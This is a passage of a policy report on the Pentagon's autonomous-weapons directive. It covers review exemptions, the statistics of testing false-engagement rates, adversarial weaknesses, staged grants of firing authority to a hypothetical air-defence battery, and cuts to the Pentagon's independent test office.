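The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, and must now notify Congress of any waiver. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them and was told that the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon.

Some weapons do not need senior review. The most important exemption here covers supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard from "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve enough weapons to overwhelm the defence. These systems may target only equipment, such as missiles, not people. The invented battery would qualify, but its developers would still have to test it, and the department's guidance must require them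 to record why it is exempt.

This exemption has a good case behind it, because a person can contribute least in these situations. But the exemption depends on what the force intends to shoot at, and Patriot crews intended to shoot only at missiles when they hit two friendly aircraft in 2003. A narrower exemption could cover only the mix of air traffic in which testers had measured the rate of false engagements, so moving to busier airspace would require a review.

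### Why decision-support software falls outside

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If a missile's own software suggests targets to its operator, the directive covers that software as part of the weapon. A separate platform such as Maven can rank a thousand targets without coming under the directive, because it does not fire weapons and an officer approves each strike. For example, the senior reviews would not have applied to the software used in the strike on the school in Minab.

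CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets by directing other weapons. This follows from the existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The directive would still not cover software that only makes recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 goes further and would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change".

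Such an extension would need a threshold, because three of the department's most senior officials cannot review every program that helps to plan a flight. They could review the few that nominate targets for attack. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a law for fiscal year 2026 already requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, and that framework could cover some of the other programs.

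The principles of responsible use that NATO allies adopted in 2021 apply to military AI in general, including planning and targeting software. They call for testing within defined uses throughout a system's life, and for a way to disengage a system that behaves unexpectedly. But they do not name officials who have to approve a system before it enters service. The American directive has a stronger approval procedure, but it covers a narrower set of systems.

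### How many trials are enough

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and that the risk of failure is acceptably low. It sets no numerical failure rate, so officials have to choose one for each weapon. Testers can then calculate how many trials they need.

Suppose a battery wrongly decides to fire at a share r of harmless aircraft. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

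(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If they see one mistake, they need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim.

| Mistakes allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a battery with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
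|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The last column shows that even a battery ten times better than the standard would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. Testers should choose the row before they start, because extending the test after each mistake gives a bad battery extra chances to pass.

Live firings can never provide enough trials to show that a system's failure rate is low. Even ten successful interceptions in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. False engagements are easier to study, since testers can disconnect the launcher, let friendly aircraft fly past and record each time the software would have fired. Testers have to measure missed threats separately, using target drones or simulated missiles.

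Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many friendly aircraft pass within range. If 200 pass each day, a battery with that rate would attack one every five days on average. If the battery is on automatic for six hours and ten friendly aircraft pass, the chance of a false engagement is about 1 per cent. The officials who approve a failure rate therefore also need to know how often the commander will use the weapon, and where.

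### Why a good test result can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble wartime conditions. Suppose the testers record 3,000 flights without a false engagement, but only 30 of the aircraft have a dead transponder. For aircraft with that fault, the result shows only that the false-engagement rate is below about 10 per cent. If the enemy starts jamming transponder signals, many more aircraft will look like those 30, and the overall figure will no longer apply. Repeating the same scenarios also adds little evidence. Thirty scenarios replayed 100 times each make 3,000 runs, but only 30 independent trials if the software responds the same way every time.

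Software updates also weaken the evidence. Repeating all 3,000 trials within the department's 30-day target for fielding new AI models would require 100 a day. The directive requires testers to confirm after each change that critical safety features still work, but not to repeat every trial. A shorter retest can find frequent new faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose one update in ten introduces a fault that makes the battery fail in one case out of 100. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the new version has this fault falls from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the fault affects only one case in 1,000, the same trials reduce the chance only to about 8 per cent.

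This is in tension with another requirement in the directive, that developers show they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick corrections are valuable in a war, but each one produces a version that has been tested less.

Enemy deception is the most serious problem, because random trials measure how often a weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. A battery that misjudges one approach path in 10,000 would probably pass the 3,000-trial test, but an enemy who discovered that path could send every missile along it. The directive therefore calls for tests against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Testers can employ a team to look for such weaknesses, but a team that finds none in two weeks has shown only that it could not find one in that time. No number of trials can establish how often the weapon would fail in the next war,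 so a commander also needs to limit the harm from an undiscovered weakness, for instance by capping the number of interceptors a battery may fire before it has to ask permission.

### Granting authority in stages

A force can rely less on one large test by giving a machine authority gradually. The following scheme applies this approach to the invented battery.

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | Grounds for stepping back |
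|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software records what it would do, but the crew does not see it | Good results in simulation, and proof that the software cannot operate the launcher | Results on live traffic are much worse than in simulation |
| Recommendation: the software advises and the crew decides | A low false-engagement rate on live traffic, and few missed threats in trials with drones | Crews do worse with the advice than without it, or accept planted errors |
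| Action with a veto: the battery fires unless an operator stops it | Operators reliably stop planted errors in the time available | Operators react too late, or veto too many valid launches |
| Action within limits: the battery fires unaided at set kinds of target, in a set place and for a set time | Thousands of trials within the limits, and reliable referral of everything outside them | A false engagement, a serious near miss, an untested update or a new enemy tactic |

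Silent running provides a great deal of evidence at little risk. At 100 friendly flights a day, the battery would record 3,000 of them in a month, and the testers could check afterwards what each aircraft was. They should not judge the system's decisions against the crew's, because the crew may have been wrong. The battery might not see any enemy missiles in that month, so the evidence on missed threats would still have to come from drones and simulation.

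The next two stages test the people as well. If operators catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Even an attentive operator cannot veto a shot in time if the battery waits five seconds before firing and the display takes eight seconds to understand. Success against slow targets at this stage would also be little evidence that operators could handle the faster missile, which leaves them far less time.

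The directive separates some of these four stages but does not prescribe them. The department can field a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review, but if it later modifies the weapon to choose its own targets, it needs the officials' approval unless an exemption applies. CSIS also recommends that the military expand autonomy gradually, starting in its own training exercises and studying how systems fail as it proceeds.

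Anduril's Altius drones are an example of a force keeping a weapon at the recommendation stage although it is technically capable of more. Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and that Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. The example does not show what evidence would persuade a commander to give the drones more authority.

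#### When to take authority back

It can be hard to tell from the number of errors whether an approval was a mistake. Suppose officials approve the battery because testing put its false-engagement rate below 1 in 1,000, and it fires at a friendly aircraft within the first 500 flights. A battery with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would do this 39 per cent of the time, so one error is weak evidence that the test was wrong. Three errors in 500 flights would be strong evidence, since a battery with that rate would make at least three only about 1.4 per cent of the time, but by then it would have attacked three friendly aircraft. Because of the harm at stake, a commander should suspend automatic fire after the first error and let investigators look for the cause.

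Returning to the previous stage is usually better than switching the weapon off, which is in effect what the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003. The commander of the hypothetical battery could require approval for firing on objects that might be aircraft and leave automatic fire on for ballistic missiles, provided the fault does not affect how the software recognises those missiles. This works only if the crew has kept practising the manual procedure.

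Near misses give earlier warning than accidents because they are more common. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would create a repository of near misses, system failures and unintended behaviour, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive already requires monitoring and a way to deactivate a weapon. But it does not make an approval lapse after a set number of failures or on a set date, so somebody has to decide to withdraw the approval.

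### Fewer testers and faster adoption

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and approves the test plans for major programmes. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also write the directive's review process into law.

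A smaller office means fewer people who can question test results without belonging to the service that wants the weapon. It does not mean that half the tests will disappear, because the armed services carry out much of the testing themselves. Independent questioning matters most for test choices that the total number of trials does not show, such as how many of the aircraft had dead transponders.

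Policy has meanwhile favoured speed. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* describes a plan to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports a similar effort to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. The Pentagon has also adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association recounts that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can no longer impose such limits, the Pentagon's own tests and reviews become more important.

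Trump's June memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for reliable and controllable systems, standard testing methods within 120 days, and an AI test range if Congress provides the money. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of revising the directive quickly, and asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

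The department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and deploy uncrewed systems across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027, about 300 days later, as the date for the command's first operational capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones in that account cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing. At 15 flights a day, a single test of 3,000 flights would take 200 of those 300 days, provided that nobody changed the software during the test.
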